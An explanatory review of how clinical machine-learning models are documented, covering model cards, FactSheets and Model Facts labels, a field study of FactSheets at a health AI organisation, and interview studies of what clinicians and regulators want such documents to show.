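# Documentation of clinical machine-learning models: what health organisations and their reviewers need it to show

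## What is model documentation, and who in health care reads it?

Hospitals, health insurers and the companies that supply them use machine-learning models to estimate who is likely to die, develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), suffer a complication after surgery or submit a fraudulent claim. Model documentation is any written record from which people outside the development team can learn what such a model is for, how its developers built and tested it, and where it fails. It may be a one-page label for doctors or a form with nearly two hundred fields. Most of its readers had no part in building the model, and many are not statisticians.

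### How a clinical prediction model works

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient to produce a numerical estimate of their risk of some outcome. Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, describe one from Duke University Health System in North Carolina that estimates the risk that a newly admitted adult will die in the hospital.

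The training data, meaning the past cases from which a model learns, came from 43,180 stays at one Duke hospital between October 2014 and December 2015. The team set aside a quarter of these for testing. For each stay, they took whether the patient died and 57 items that staff had recorded before the admission order, including age, laboratory results, vital signs and medication. Software, rather than doctors, produced the rules by looking for patterns in those items that separated the patients who died from those who lived. The method, gradient boosting, adds together many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones.

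For a new patient, the model returns a score between 0 and 1. The Duke team adjusted the scores to match real death rates, so about ten of every hundred patients with a score of 0.10 would be expected to die. This match between predicted and actual rates is called calibration, and not every score has it. Epic, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, sells a sepsis model whose second version gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a higher score means a higher risk but is not a probability. A nurse could easily mistake a score of 25 for a 25% chance of sepsis, and could not tell from the number alone that this was wrong.

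A score changes nothing until someone decides how high it must be before staff act. That cut-off is the alert threshold. Brajer and colleagues worked out what different thresholds would mean for a hospital that admits 100 patients a day:

| Threshold | Share of deaths the model catches (sensitivity) | Alerts per day | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true (positive predictive value) |
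|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 88% | 39.9 | 2.1 | 37.8 | 5% |
| 0.04 | 61% | 11.9 | 1.5 | 10.4 | 12% |
| 0.10 | 44% | 4.8 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 22% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 41% |

The choice of row depends not only on statistics but also on how many alerts the staff can handle and what they do in response, since a needless conversation does less harm than a needless operation. For this reason, *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model for Postoperative In-Hospital Mortality* recommends no universal threshold for its model of death after surgery. It proposes that each hospital estimate its own death rate and the number of alerts per 1,000 operations it can accept, choose how many deaths it wants the model to flag, and then set the threshold using its own data.

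Validation means testing a model on cases it did not learn from. The easiest test uses hospital stays that the developers set aside from the original data. External validation, which is harder, uses data from places or periods not used to build the model. In local validation, an organisation that is considering a model tests it on its own patients. The Duke team tested their model on the stays they had set aside, on 2018 patients at the same hospital, and on 2018 patients at two community hospitals. Finally, for two months in 2019, they ran it "silently" on new admissions, so that it produced scores but no clinician saw them.

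They summarised each test with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Duke model's AUC was 0.87 on the stays set aside, 0.85 on later patients at the same hospital, 0.89 and 0.84 at the community hospitals, and 0.86 in the silent run.

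Those figures are good and steady, but an AUC leaves out a lot. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, point out that it doesn't reflect how common the outcome is or how well the model is calibrated, and gives clinicians no guidance on how to respond to an alert. The Duke results support this. Between the 2014–2015 data and the silent run, the AUC hardly changed, but the death rate fell from 3.0% to 1.6%. With the threshold set to catch 60% of deaths, the share of true alerts therefore dropped from 12% to 8.5%. Staff would have had to investigate about twelve alerts, instead of eight, to find one patient who went on to die.

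### Why most people must rely on documents

Few of the people who decide about a model can inspect and test it themselves. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals in a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals used predictive models. Of those using them, 74% had models from the company that supplies their health-record software, 68% from other outside developers, and 55% had some of their own (a hospital could name several sources). Even when a hospital builds its own model, the doctors on the wards and the managers who approve it usually did not write the code.

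Daily use is a poor substitute for testing. Hundreds of US hospitals used the first version of Epic's sepsis model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which recounts the episode, explains that nobody on the wards had noticed because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from them how a model performs across a population.

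At a threshold of 0.04, the Duke model's alerts are also correct 12% of the time. The two models predict different things, so this doesn't show which is better, but a doctor who went only by the alerts would have found about one in eight correct with either model. The large difference between the models is in how many patients they miss, and a missed patient produces no alert. Documentation can include that figure only if somebody has tested the model and recorded the result. For the sepsis model, it took an outside team to do that.

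Performance figures leave out some facts that clinicians need, such as when a score becomes available. The Duke model runs once a day, at five in the morning, on data from the day before. A score therefore arrives between 5 and 29 hours after admission, so doctors cannot use it when they admit a patient.

### The readers and their questions

People read model documentation in order to do a job, and the job decides what they look for.

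Inside the supplier, **data scientists** want to know how colleagues built the model and whether it could be improved, so they need details of the training data and a history of tests. **Regulatory staff**, who have to show that the product meets the rules, ask what could go wrong and what the developers have done about it. **Customer-facing staff**, who present the model to buyers, need to know how good it is, in words they can defend to someone who has just seen a competitor's product.

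A **buyer** wants to know whether the model will work on its own patients and whether it improves on what is already in place. In a hospital, a **review committee** often takes up the question, and must decide whether the model should run there, for which patients, and under what conditions someone should switch it off. A **clinician** needs to know what to do differently for a particular patient because of the score, and when to ignore it. Clinicians are one kind of domain expert, a person who knows the field in which the model works, as an investigator does for a fraud model. An **insurer** may be a buyer too, but it must also be able to justify to its own regulator how a model affected a claim or a customer.

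These questions overlap, and one person may hold two of the jobs, but there is some evidence that readers' questions differ by role. *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022) reports interviews with ten readers of documentation at one health AI organisation. The gaps they noticed in the documentation depended heavily on their role. Ten interviews can establish that such differences exist, but not how common they are elsewhere.

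Patients are a recent addition to the audience for model documentation. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier forms of documentation largely overlooked them. Theirs was also a small interview study, in which they showed prototype labels to 18 people with heart conditions. The participants wanted more detail about the technology and external reasons to trust it, such as its regulatory status.

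### Where the main forms came from

Three proposals from 2018 to 2020 shaped most of the documentation these readers now receive. All three concern models that people will use. Reporting guidelines for journal papers, by contrast, serve openness in research and are not meant to support routine clinical use, as Barragán-Montero, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues (2026) note in *AID-RT*.

IBM's **FactSheet** came first, in August 2018. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer gives written assurance that a product meets stated requirements. Telecommunications and transport companies use such declarations, often voluntarily, and usually run the tests themselves. A FactSheet would cover an AI service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. Its intended readers were mainly software developers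 who build products on an online AI service. They see the service's inputs and outputs, and typically know less about machine learning than the data scientists who made it.

Arnold and colleagues saw that self-declaration lets a supplier choose measures that make its product look good, so they wanted the industry to standardise the tests. They also doubted that a single list of items could suit every field. IBM researchers later addressed this concern with a method in which the documentation team asks readers what they need before deciding which items to include.

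The **model card** followed two months later. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, most of them at Google, proposed a record of one or two pages and presented it at a conference in January 2019, the date that people usually attach to it. The card has nine sections. For the Duke mortality model they might hold the following:

| Section | What belongs in it | Duke mortality model |
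|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, contact | Duke; gradient-boosted decision trees |
| Intended use | Tasks and users in view; uses to avoid | Early talks about goals of care; not triage for intensive care |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and settings across which performance may vary | Age, sex, race, type and source of admission, missing data |
| Metrics | Measures and thresholds, with reasons for choosing them | AUC; sensitivity and share of true alerts at each threshold |
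| Evaluation data | Test data, and why the developers chose them | Stays set aside from 2014–2015; three hospitals in 2018; silent run in 2019 |
| Training data | The same detail, or at least the mix of groups if the data are confidential | One hospital, October 2014 to December 2015 |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Sensitivity and share of true alerts for each patient group |
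| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, bearing on human life, possible harms | Scores may influence care near the end of life |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in testing; further advice | All three hospitals belong to one health system |

Mitchell and colleagues pressed hardest for results to be broken down by group. One of their worked examples is a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its errors look modest overall, but when it reports that an older man is smiling, it is wrong far more often than for other people, a difference that an average would hide. Their other example, a program that scores online comments for toxicity, compares an early version with a much later one to show how much a model can change and why each release needs a new card.

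Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for machine-learning practitioners, software developers, policymakers, organisations that are thinking of adopting a model, and people whom a model affects. They did not mention clinicians separately. They warned that a card is only as useful and accurate as its creator is honest, and they thought standards strict enough to prevent misleading cards were unlikely in the near term.

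The **Model Facts label** was the first of the three for doctors and nurses, and it grew out of the Duke mortality model. According to Sendak and colleagues, the team had agreed that the model should prompt early talks about a patient's wishes and about palliative care. Then someone at a planning meeting asked whether it could also help to decide who should get an intensive-care bed. This worried the team because of an earlier model for predicting death from pneumonia, which a group at Microsoft Research had described in 2015. That model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If anyone had used the score to decide who needed less treatment, patients with asthma would have lost the care that made their scores low.

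Sendak and colleagues concluded that information about a model must accompany it, because clinicians often use a model without seeing the paper behind it. Their one-page label borrows its layout from product labels, especially those on medicines. Yoo and colleagues recount that US regulators have used a standard "Drug Facts" label on over-the-counter drugs since 1999. Sendak's label gives the model's name, location and version, a summary, how the model arrives at a score, validation and performance, uses and directions, warnings, and other information. The first example, for a sepsis model, warns against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, using it after a patient's first episode of sepsis, and assigning treatment automatically from the score. A hospital that adopts the model needs a new label with figures from its own patients, much as doctors choose antibiotics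 based on local resistance data.

The comparison with medicines makes the Model Facts label seem slightly better tested than it was. Researchers had tested a related format, the "drug facts box", in several randomised trials, but nobody had done so for the Model Facts label. Sendak and colleagues said it needed rigorous testing and was not ready for immediate adoption.

Both the label and the card have grown since. The current template, Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025), includes the items that a US disclosure rule required. It puts the frequency of the outcome next to the AUC, and has fields for who paid for the model and who tested it externally, as well as a line headed "Discontinue use if". Barragán-Montero and colleagues developed a much longer model card for radiotherapy, with 198 fields, 131 of them compulsory. A completed copy can easily run past ten pages,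 which they concede may overload the reader. Their suggested remedies include layered formats that would show each kind of user the information they can act on.

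## What did the staff of one health AI organisation ask for?

A layered format helps only if its designers know which reader needs which layer, which they can learn by asking readers. In *A Field Study of a Human-Centered Process for Increasing AI Transparency*, Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022) followed an organisation that makes AI models for health care while its staff wrote FactSheets for four of the models. The researchers then asked ten readers how good the FactSheets were and what was still missing.

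The study first appeared in January 2022, and the researchers revised and retitled it in March 2024 without changing the interviews or results. They added that the participants worked in a different part of the researchers' own company, IBM, and that the study concerns documentation for internal use. Both facts affect how far the results apply to a hospital.

### The FactSheets method

Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2021), in *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, had set out the method the year before. They had noticed that people who build models struggle to imagine what others need to know, and often write for someone with too much expertise. Readers, for their part, may not know what they need until somebody takes them through it. The method puts a documentation team between the two groups and gives it seven steps:

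1. The team talks to the people who will read the documentation. It asks what they do now, what decisions they will base on the document, and how much they know about data science and the model's field.
2. It talks to the people who hold the facts, mainly data scientists, about what they could record. Software can capture some facts automatically, but others, such as a model's purpose, have to come from a person.
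3. It draws up a template, which is a list of fields or questions. A template might begin with "What is this model for?" and go on to the uses for which the model is well or badly suited.
4. It fills in the template itself, as a quick check for fields that are missing or unclear.
5. The people who hold the facts fill it in properly, each for their own part of the work.
6. The team takes the result to readers, one role at a time. Each reader goes through it item by item, points out what is missing, superfluous or confusing, and ranks the contents by importance.
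7. The team starts again for other audiences, such as review boards, regulators, sales staff or the people whom a model affects.

In practice the steps overlap, and a team may repeat them several times. Richards and colleagues advise starting with a half-hour conversation with one person in each role. That is sensible for a team with a document to write, but it is a much weaker basis for general claims about what regulatory staff or data scientists want. The 2022 study relies on similarly small numbers.

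### The models and the interviews

The four models had little in common except that they all belonged to health care:

| Model | What it does | FactSheet at the time | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid fraud | Helps investigators of fraud, waste and abuse find relevant information in insurance policy | Finished | 2 with the documentation team, 7 with readers |
| Hospital mortality | Predicts the relative risk of death for a hospital stay; already in its 21st version | Finished | 3 with the team, 3 with readers |
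| Surgical complications | Identifies possible complications so that staff can try to prevent them; still in development | Draft | 1 with the team |
| Social factors | Identifies populations whose health would probably improve if their social circumstances did | Draft | 1 with the team |

Medicaid is the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The researchers held 17 interviews with 16 people, because one data scientist had worked on two of the models. Interviews with the documentation teams lasted about an hour, and those with readers about half an hour. Everyone had the FactSheet to hand and was interviewed within two weeks of its completion, or within one week of a first draft. The researchers did not watch anyone at work over the three months, so they relied on what people remembered.

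No one on the documentation teams had training in this kind of design. To save time, a data scientist on the fraud models skipped the first step, speaking to readers, and began from an example on IBM's website. Much of what he wrote didn't suit his readers, and he had to redo it. After that his colleagues spoke to readers first, and three of the six team members later called this the most important step. They also followed the method's order less strictly, showing readers each part as soon as there was enough of it to judge. Another member of the fraud team found no guidance on how long the work should take, and so drew up a six-week schedule.

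In all seven team interviews, people said that the method would make their documentation more consistent. In five, they said it had uncovered needs they had not known about. They were less sure of its wider effects, crediting it with better documentation practices in only three interviews and with identifying new readers in two.

### What went into the template

The fraud team's template has 25 published fields in five groups. (The researchers left out the proprietary ones.)

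| Group | Fields | Among the additions made during the study |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Name; version and dates; problem solved; maturity ratings; contact | Maturity |
| Intended use | Field in which the model is meant to work; who uses its output, for what, when and how | |
| Data and model | Training data; patient group or therapeutic area; description of the model; inputs and outputs; internal test data; external validation data | |
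| Performance | Expected performance and resistance to hostile inputs; actual performance; bias and fairness; ability to explain predictions | |
| Usage considerations | Conditions in which the model does well or badly; number and speed of predictions; when to stop using it; data needed to run it; technology needed to run it; how much error the use can tolerate; advantages over competitors; other possible uses | Usage considerations; data and technology needed to run the model |

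The team also added regulatory requirements, though no field of that name is among the published ones.

The first four groups contain much the same information as a model card. The named additions mostly concern what happens after development: how ready the model is, what a system must supply before the model can run, and which legal requirements apply. One field in the last group, "Discontinue use if", has the same wording as a line on Duke's current Model Facts label. Another, on advantages over competitors, is included because some of the organisation's models have commercial competitors. Colleagues who sell the model can use this field, but a hospital should treat the entry as a sales claim because the supplier writes it.

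Filling in the fields was useful in itself. A researcher on the social factors model said it made her team answer questions they "may have thought about, but never documented in any way". Readers' comments changed both the list of fields and the wording. One team shortened its description of the problem so that colleagues could paste it into messages to customers.

### What each reader found missing

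The interviewers asked each reader to rate seven statements about the FactSheet, such as "The FactSheet has all the information that I require for my use case." Wherever a reader chose anything below "strongly agree", they asked what was missing or needed changing. The answers were as follows, with an asterisk on items that more than one reader named:

| Reader's role | Model | What was missing |
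|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | Fraud | Nothing |
| Product manager | Fraud | Comparison with competing products\*; where the model is already in use\*; its customers; its price; its maturity; links to marketing material, presentations and demonstrations |
| Regulatory | Fraud | Comparison with competing products\*; the process the model replaces; benefits and costs of deployment; access information; a summary of evaluations; known risks; what the developers have done about those risks; how to interpret the performance measures\*; details of turning the model into a product |
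| Customer-facing | Fraud | Comparison with competing products\*; what the performance measures mean for the business use; how to interpret them\*; good and bad ranges for them\*; business context |
| Business analyst | Fraud | Good and bad ranges for the performance measures\* |
| Research | Fraud | Data sources; how the developers cleaned the data; limits of the data; details of training; the background of the domain experts; definitions of bias; definitions of explainability |
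| Data scientist | Fraud | Where the model is already in use\*; opportunities to improve it; customer feedback; history of evaluations |
| Consultant | Mortality | Nothing |
| Database administrator | Mortality | Nothing |
| Customer-facing | Mortality | Evaluation specific to the customer |

Most of these requests are easy to connect to the job of the person who made them. For example, the regulatory reader asked for the known risks and what the developers had done about them. No published field is specifically for either, although those on bias, poor conditions and when to stop come close. The same reader asked about the process the model replaces, which makes sense because a model that misses a tenth of cases may be an improvement or a danger, depending on how many the old process missed.

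Three people who read the fraud FactSheet had trouble with the numbers in it. The business analyst roughly understood what the performance scores measured but not what they meant for the task, and asked, "What's a good range? What's a bad range?" The customer-facing reader asked for the same ranges and, like the regulatory reader, wanted help interpreting the measures.

Readers asked about maturity, training data and advantages over competitors, even though the template already had fields for all three. Piorkowski and colleagues explain that the template included information on competitors but readers wanted more. A documentation team could therefore include every field on the list and still leave readers dissatisfied if the entries give too little detail for the people who need them most.

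### How readers rated the FactSheets

The seven statements covered completeness, supporting evidence, vocabulary, ease of understanding, layout, organisation, and the choice of text, tables and figures. Readers answered on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and gave high marks on all seven. None of the statements covered the FactSheet's accuracy, which most of these readers could hardly have checked.

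Readers gave high marks for completeness but also identified 28 missing items. Piorkowski and colleagues suggest that the teams may not have gone back to readers often enough (they averaged two rounds), or may have left things out on purpose to keep the document short. Another possibility is that readers noticed the gaps only when interviewers asked them to consider the document from seven angles. If so, a team that only asks readers whether they are happy with a document will miss many of its gaps.

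Readers most praised having everything in one place. Before, someone asking about a model might go through two colleagues, only to receive an old spreadsheet that pointed to a person who had since left. Seven of the ten readers agreed that the FactSheet was a good point of entry to the parts that concerned them. The regulatory reader expected it to replace some of the preparation that had taken three meetings with five or six people. The consultant could copy a paragraph into a client document, knowing the wording was approved.

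Nine of the ten readers thought the FactSheet was better than their previous documentation. The tenth, the customer-facing reader of the mortality model, already knew that model and saw no benefit over its existing documents. Piorkowski and colleagues suggest she may be an outlier. But she was one of only three people who judged that FactSheet, and her reaction is what one would expect if a FactSheet helps most when earlier records are scattered or the reader is new to the model.

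### What the work cost

Each team member estimated the time they had spent on the template and the FactSheet, including meetings:

| Model | Hours per team member |
|---|---|
| Medicaid fraud | 15 and 24 |
| Hospital mortality | 10, 8 and 15 |
| Surgical complications (draft) | 24 |
| Social factors (draft) | 6 to 8 |

A single FactSheet took longer to produce than the 6 to 24 hours that Piorkowski and colleagues give in their summary of the study, because those figures are per person. The two people interviewed about the fraud models spent a total of 39 hours, and the three interviewed about the mortality model spent 33. Neither total includes the time readers spent.

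Team members most often mentioned the burden of arranging time with readers. Richards and colleagues, who reported early results from three teams at the company, found that about half the work on a FactSheet went into gathering readers' comments and revising in response. Some of the remaining work was searching for information. Two team members had models whose records were kept in many different places, and one spent much of her time reading documents that did not contain what she needed. People who did not know the answers to all the questions in a FactSheet also found it hard to fill in a first draft.

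A week's work is small compared with the effort of building a clinical model, but this organisation had chosen to try the method, and others may see less reason to. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners at AI companies, large technology firms and consultancies. Some said documentation did not count towards promotion, and a start-up founder called it a "luxury". All 24 already worked on documentation in some form, so the sample probably leaves out people with no interest in it.

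### Was it the role, the model or the person?

Piorkowski and colleagues take the list of missing items as evidence that readers in different roles have markedly different needs. At first sight the list supports this, since 24 of the 28 items each came from only one reader.

The ten readers held nine different roles, and eight of those roles had only one reader each. When the regulatory reader and the data scientist asked for different things, the reason may have been their jobs, or they may just have differed as individuals. The researchers would have needed several people in each role to tell which.

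Only the customer-facing role had two people, and their lists have no item in common. Piorkowski and colleagues describe both as concerned with how good the model is and how it compares with competitors, yet the one who read the mortality FactSheet asked only for an evaluation specific to the customer. Each of the four items that came up more than once was requested by people in different roles. I would not conclude much from one pair, especially as the two judged different models, but this is the study's only comparison within a role, and it does not support the idea that people in the same job ask for the same things.

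The requests may also depend on which model the readers were judging. Seven of the ten readers judged the fraud FactSheet, and they made all but one of the requests. The mortality model was in its 21st version and already had documentation, its team had started from the fraud team's template, and most of its readers held different jobs from the fraud readers. Any of these differences could explain why its readers found so little missing. Nobody knows whether a regulatory reader would have made as many requests about the mortality model.

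The fraud models are also an odd basis for conclusions about clinical documentation. They help an investigator find information in insurance policy, so they are closer to a search tool than to a score that might change a patient's treatment. The domain expert who found nothing missing was an expert in that setting. The interviewers asked about gaps only after a rating below "strongly agree", so a blank entry may mean that the FactSheet held everything this person needed, or only that they rated it generously. The blank entry is poor evidence that domain experts in general need less. Other researchers have since interviewed clinicians directly.

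The study also included no buyers. The results make clear that the two readers listed as "customer" were customer-facing staff, so their requests are second-hand evidence of what buyers ask. The regulatory reader worked for the supplier, not for a regulator. Two readers valued the FactSheet partly because it told them which colleague to ask, but a hospital's review committee may have to decide on the document alone.

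### Did asking readers make the documents better?

The study measured satisfaction but did not test whether readers of a FactSheet understood the model better, spotted problems sooner or made better decisions than they would have with the old documents. The readers may also have rated the method more favourably because their own company had invented it and some of its inventors took part in the interviews.

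The study did not include a comparison with a fixed template either. The benefit that readers mentioned most, having everything in one place, would come from any carefully completed form, whether or not the team had consulted readers about the fields. The study's best evidence for consulting them comes from only one person, a data scientist who skipped that step and had to rewrite his draft.

An earlier experiment gives some reason for caution. In *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems* (2020), which Piorkowski and Richards also worked on, 19 people who had built models each had 20 minutes to write one section of documentation. All wrote for the same imaginary reader, a technically trained newcomer to machine learning. Seven had no further help, six saw examples of FactSheets, and six first answered questions about what the reader would want and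 which terms she might not know. Three experienced judges then rated the sections on nine aspects of quality.

The judges' scores did not differ significantly between the groups. If anything, the writers who had answered questions about the reader did slightly worse. With six or seven people in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested something narrower than the FactSheets method, since the writers had to imagine what the reader needed instead of asking her. The two results are compatible if the useful part of the method is the conversation with a real reader, but neither study tested that directly.

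### A shared core with additions

Piorkowski and colleagues conclude that no single template will suit every model and reader. They expect most organisations to start with a common base and extend it. The base would contain facts such as a model's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, which proved useful both in this study and in quite different fields. The extensions would depend on the setting. For example, the documentation might give the therapeutic area of a health model or compare a product on sale with its competitors.

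In the original 2022 version, Piorkowski and colleagues also proposed arranging the information in tiers, with a nearly universal summary at the top and more specialised detail below. They compared this to product comparisons, where a buyer sees capacity and energy rating first and can then look up how each setting works. They thought that needs at the detailed levels were "unlikely to overlap across roles". The 2024 revision leaves out this discussion but rejects a single template more firmly, changing "will likely not suffice" to "will not suffice", although it draws on the same interviews.

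The researchers had started from the same conclusion. In 2021, after making nearly two dozen FactSheets for models that did such things as forecast the weather and predict crop yields, Richards and colleagues wrote that one size does not fit all. That experience gives the belief some support, but the health study tried out a method built on the belief and did not independently test whether it is true.

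The case for a core is fairly good. The fraud team's template was the starting point for three very different models, and its later users had little extra work to do. This also suggests that one organisation can use a single template for many models, without tailoring a new form to each, so long as somebody first adapts the template to the organisation.

The case for separate additions by role is weaker, because readers' needs overlapped more than the original version of the study suggests. Readers did ask for different things, and Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that ran documentation pilots elsewhere, lists tailoring to different audiences among its three main themes. But three of the seven readers of the fraud FactSheet wanted help with the performance measures, and they came from regulatory, customer-facing and business roles. An explanation of what the measures mean therefore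 belongs in the part that everyone reads. A statement of where the model is already in use probably belongs there too, since both the product manager and the data scientist wanted one.

Known risks are harder to place, because only the regulatory reader asked for them. A team that followed only its interviews would put them in a regulatory section, where a doctor or a hospital manager might never look. But Richards and colleagues warn that readers may not know what they need, and a person who has never heard of a particular failure cannot ask about it. Interviews are therefore good for finding out what to add to a template, but much less reliable for deciding what a reader can do without.

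How much a document should contain may depend on more than the reader's role. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports a later exercise at Geneva University Hospitals, which began with 29 respondents. The participants set a higher minimum level of transparency for systems that would intervene more deeply in care, with the lowest for informing a patient and the highest for treatment. On that view, the same doctor would need a fuller document for a model that recommends treatment than for one that supplies background information.

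## What do clinicians want to be told, and do they understand what they get?

All ten readers in the FactSheets study worked for the supplier, so the study is a poor guide to what a doctor on a ward would ask. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from late 2024 with eight clinicians in the Netherlands, whose specialties included oncology, cardiology and radiology, and eight AI experts who had developed or introduced models in health care.

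The sample is small, and the eight clinicians in it were probably keener on AI than most doctors. All of them worked in academic or specialised centres and had already come across AI tools. The researchers had invited 26 clinicians, and eight of the 18 who did not take part said they lacked time.

In the last part of the interview, each participant looked at three documents about the same model: a model card, a Model Facts label and a completed TRIPOD-AI checklist. TRIPOD-AI is a standard for what a journal paper on a prediction model should report. Participants commented on the documents but took no test, so the interviews are better evidence of what they wanted than of what they understood.

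### What the two groups asked for

Both groups wanted to know whose data the model had learned from, because a clinician has to judge whether a patient resembles the people in the training data. Participants asked where the data came from, how many patients they covered and which patients the developers had left out. One clinician gave the hypothetical example of a model that does not apply in pregnancy or to people with a body mass index over 30, and thought a doctor at work would lose sight of such limits unless they were clearly stated.

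They also wanted to know about class imbalance, which arises when some categories in the data are much rarer than others. The experts raised it before they saw any examples. The clinicians called it very important once they saw it in the TRIPOD-AI document, although they found the entry too technical. Richards and colleagues had warned that readers may not know what they need, and this looks like an example.

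Participants agreed that an AUC was not enough to show performance, but they did not agree on what to show instead or how good a model has to be. Some clinicians preferred sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged), with the thresholds that matter for treatment. One pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still bad if the balance between the two is wrong for the question at hand. Another could work out what the measures meant but not "whether it's good or not". The business analyst had the same trouble with the fraud FactSheet.

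The experts wanted to add an uncertainty band to show clinicians when a patient is unusual for the model. Some participants suggested P values, because doctors know them from their training. Familiarity is a doubtful reason to choose a measure, since doctors cannot estimate from a P value how many alerts will be false.

Participants welcomed sections on limits and inappropriate uses, but many experts thought developers fill them in too vaguely. They also acknowledged that developers cannot write these sections well alone, because someone with little clinical background can't easily judge which failures are critical.

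The two groups differed most over how to enforce the limits. The experts thought it safest to build them into the software, for example by blocking predictions for patients outside the model's scope. Some clinicians wanted to decide the scope for themselves. One argued that people of the same age can differ greatly in health, and that a clinician should be free to interpret this. The clinicians also disagreed about pop-up warnings, which some expected colleagues to tire of or ignore.

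Participants also wanted the information inside the software they already use, with a short summary first and more detail on request. Many clinicians said they or their colleagues had no time to read up on a model. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026), a European qualitative study, likewise reports that clinicians lack the time, the training and the information from manufacturers to check AI tools themselves.

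### What they thought of the three formats

No format satisfied everyone:

| Format | What participants liked | What they found wanting |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Little; it was the least popular of the three | Too far from what they wanted for clinical use |
| Model Facts label | The first page, which they liked best of all; short and focused on use in the clinic | Size of the training data, class imbalance, and rules for including and excluding patients |
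| TRIPOD-AI checklist | Its detail on the training data; its likeness to a journal paper | Technical wording; some clinicians would sooner read the whole paper |

One clinician would have chosen TRIPOD-AI for background and Model Facts for applying the model. Participants generally recommended combining the formats, which fits the idea of a shared core with additions.

The ranking is weak evidence. Everyone saw the documents in the same order, and the researchers deliberately wrote one in bullet points, one in prose and one as a table. A participant who preferred one document may have preferred only its layout.

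### How much do readers understand?

Twenty-four people involved in health care read the documentation of a sepsis model at an interdisciplinary workshop reported in 2025. On average, they understood 65% of it. Their AI literacy was moderate, with a mean test score of 40 out of 65. Technical jargon, unexplained abbreviations, missing context and densely presented data made the documentation harder to understand, and participants asked for simpler language, clear explanations and visual aids.

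Mingels and colleagues report that the parts readers did not understand included the Model Facts material and its table of performance and validation results. The Dutch participants nevertheless liked the Model Facts format best. A short page is evidently more pleasant to read, but a doctor may still not understand the numbers on it.

An average of 65% does not show which third people missed. A clinician who misunderstood the warnings could harm a patient, which is much more serious than not understanding the type of algorithm. The participants also came from several professions, so the figure is not an estimate for doctors alone.

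Visual aids need testing as much as text does. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which regulators, health professionals and data scientists, convened by the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, looked at models for predicting heart attacks. The group saw bar charts of how much each fact about a patient had raised or lowered a prediction. The data scientists found these charts simple, but the clinicians found them hard to interpret and thought they would take too long to read in a busy clinic.

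### What regulators asked for and clinicians did not

The regulators in the workshops wanted documentation to name the patient groups for whom a model performs poorly and the situations in which it fails. The clinicians gave priority to the data and clinical assumptions behind the model, so that they could check these against medical knowledge. They had little interest in how the algorithm worked and preferred a concise briefing before they started using the model.

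These requests may come from the same worry, but they produce different information. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a model suits patients over 80. A description of the training data might show thousands of such patients, but the model could still predict badly for them, and only separate results for that age group would reveal it. One of the Dutch experts suspected that most doctors take an AUC to apply equally to every patient. If so, clinicians need the information regulators ask for, even though clinicians are less likely to request it.

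Alattal and colleagues list 18 members of the expert group, five of them from the regulator, but do not say how many people held each view. The contrast is also a matter of emphasis, since everyone at the workshops, including the clinicians, thought staff should learn when to avoid a model over fairness or safety concerns.

The Dutch experts wanted an uncertainty band, but a model can be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. The group looked at two predictions by a neural network, one correct and one wrong, and the model was 97% confident in both. A confidence figure can therefore falsely reassure a clinician unless the documentation also shows how often such confident predictions are correct.

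### Learning by trying, and relying on others

Later in 2026, the Dutch team reanalysed the same 16 interviews in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026). They criticise the assumption behind their first study that more and better information would lead to safe use. Social scientists call this the "deficit model", because it treats mistrust of a technology as a lack of knowledge. The team did not interview anyone new to confirm their reinterpretation.

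No fixed package of information seems to suit all clinicians. Some found information excessive that others found useful, depending on their role, their experience with AI and the decision they faced. Clinicians cared less about how a model works than about what to do with its output and how much weight to give it against their own judgement.

Clinicians also learned about a model by varying its inputs to see how the output changed, sometimes with made-up patients and sometimes with real ones. One described entering an age of 70 for an 80-year-old who seemed unusually fit, to see how a more vigorous patient would respond to the treatment.

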